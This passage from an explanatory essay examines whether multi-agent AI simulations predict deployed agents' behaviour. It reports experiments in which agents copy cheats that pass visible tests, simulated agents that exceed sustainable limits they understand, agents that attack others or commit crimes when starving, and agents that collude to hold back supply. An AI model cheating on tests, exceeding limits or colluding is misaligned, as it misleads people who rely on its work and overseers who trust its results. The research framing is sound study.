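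Vaid also planted one permanent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbors. On one problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat. How much cheating spreads therefore depends heavily on the task, even when the model is the same and a cheater is in view.

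How often agents cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may change with the setting.

These experiments bear on cooperation because an agent that obeys the rule gives up a passing result, while whoever relies on the code benefits. But the experiments have no resource stock, upkeep or deaths, and one agent's cheating takes nothing away from another. They show that agents can quickly stop obeying the rule once they see a violation succeed. Whether a population would then die out depends on how fast the resource regrows and how much of it agents need, which Vaid did not study.

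### Early warnings and reasons for doubt

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that society should prepare for such failures before large groups of AI agents become common. They distinguish miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, in which the agents' goals differ. The jam in the quota example would be miscoordination if all ten agents worked for one company on one project, and could be conflict if they worked for rivals. The distinction matters because one company can change the retry rule for all its agents, while rivals need an agreement or an outside rule.

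The third category is collusion, in which agents cooperate when they should not. For example, agents acting for sellers might all hold back supply to raise prices. More cooperation among agents is therefore not always better for people. This problem hardly arises in simulations where the agents sharing the lake are the only ones affected.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to trade with each other faster than people can supervise. They focus on permeability, meaning how easily events in the agents' economy affect the human one. Their main precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse widely blamed on automated trading. If the agents' economy is permeable, a similar crash could harm people who never used an agent.

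Tomašev and colleagues suggest auctions for scarce resources and a separate currency for agents that would partly shield the human economy. In the quota example, an auction would discourage agents from sending every request twice. But agents with larger budgets could outbid the rest, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that unequal agents may widen inequality between their users. They also point out that no single company controls the permeability between the agent and human economies, so limiting it is itself a collective action problem.

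Both groups reasoned mostly from known mechanisms and past events, and neither had measurements of a large agent economy. Hammond and colleagues acknowledged in early 2025 that groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare, and called for research on how well simulations match real deployments.

According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, Emergence AI compares ordinary tests to exams and argues that long runs in its simulated towns, which are open worlds with live news and weather, give a better picture of how agents will behave. Longer runs give slow processes time to appear, but they don't make the incentives more realistic, and few deployed agents have to win votes to avoid being shut down.

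The simulations provide the best reasons to doubt that their results carry over to deployed agents. Adding one sentence about a game changed how often starving agents attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared freely in one survival simulation but never in another. Vaid found the same sensitivity in a more realistic task. One sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests raised cheating among agents working alone to 30 of 68. Among team agents with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

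This sensitivity to the prompt also matters for deployed agents, because they too act on written instructions. Results from one prompt are a poor guide to behavior under another. The Wikimedia cases also suggest that the focus on survival may be misplaced, since crawlers and agents can overload a service just by carrying out their tasks, even when nothing threatens their survival.

### Which findings transfer

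Findings that something can happen carry over most easily to deployed agents. The kings in Borah's simulation showed that a language model can understand a sustainable limit and still exceed it. Even if this behavior is rare in practice, designers can no longer assume that an agent that understands a limit will stay within it. A mathematical model's finding that collapse is possible applies only to systems that share its assumptions.

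An effect seen in a simulation will have the same direction in deployed agents only if its cause is also present there. Discussion helped in GovSim, where talking used no resources, but not in *The Energy Society*, where it used energy. Generating text usually uses resources in deployment too, so whether deployed agents should talk more depends on whether coordinating saves more than the talking uses.

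The formula for a threshold may carry over to deployed agents, but the specific number does not. For example, the quota jams at a backlog of 20 requests if a rejection uses half as many resources as an answer, but at 100 if it uses a tenth as many. Johnson's switch near half capacity is an even weaker guide, because agents that flip fair coins also produce it.

The rates measured in simulations carry over least to deployed agents, because they depend on the model, the prompt and the task, and companies keep changing all three. Neither GPT-4o's 53 percent success rate in GovSim nor Vaid's 94 percent is an estimate for deployed agents.

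A simulation could reproduce a service's traffic and still have the wrong mechanism, as the Artificial Anasazi model shows. A field test would therefore have to change something, such as how long agents wait to retry after a rejection. A company could randomly divide its agents between two identical sets of servers, with one group retrying immediately and the other waiting longer after each failure. The researchers would publish the simulation's prediction before the test.

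They would need to log every request, not just a sample, along with the agent, model and operator behind it. They would also have to measure how much capacity goes to rejecting requests, how much work the agents complete, how long human users wait and how many hours people spend on repairs. For each agent that stops, they would record whether it ran out of money, crashed or was switched off by its operator. If, with the same workload and capacity, agents ran out of money much more often in the group that retried immediately, the retry rule would be the likely cause, and those shutdowns would count as avoidable.
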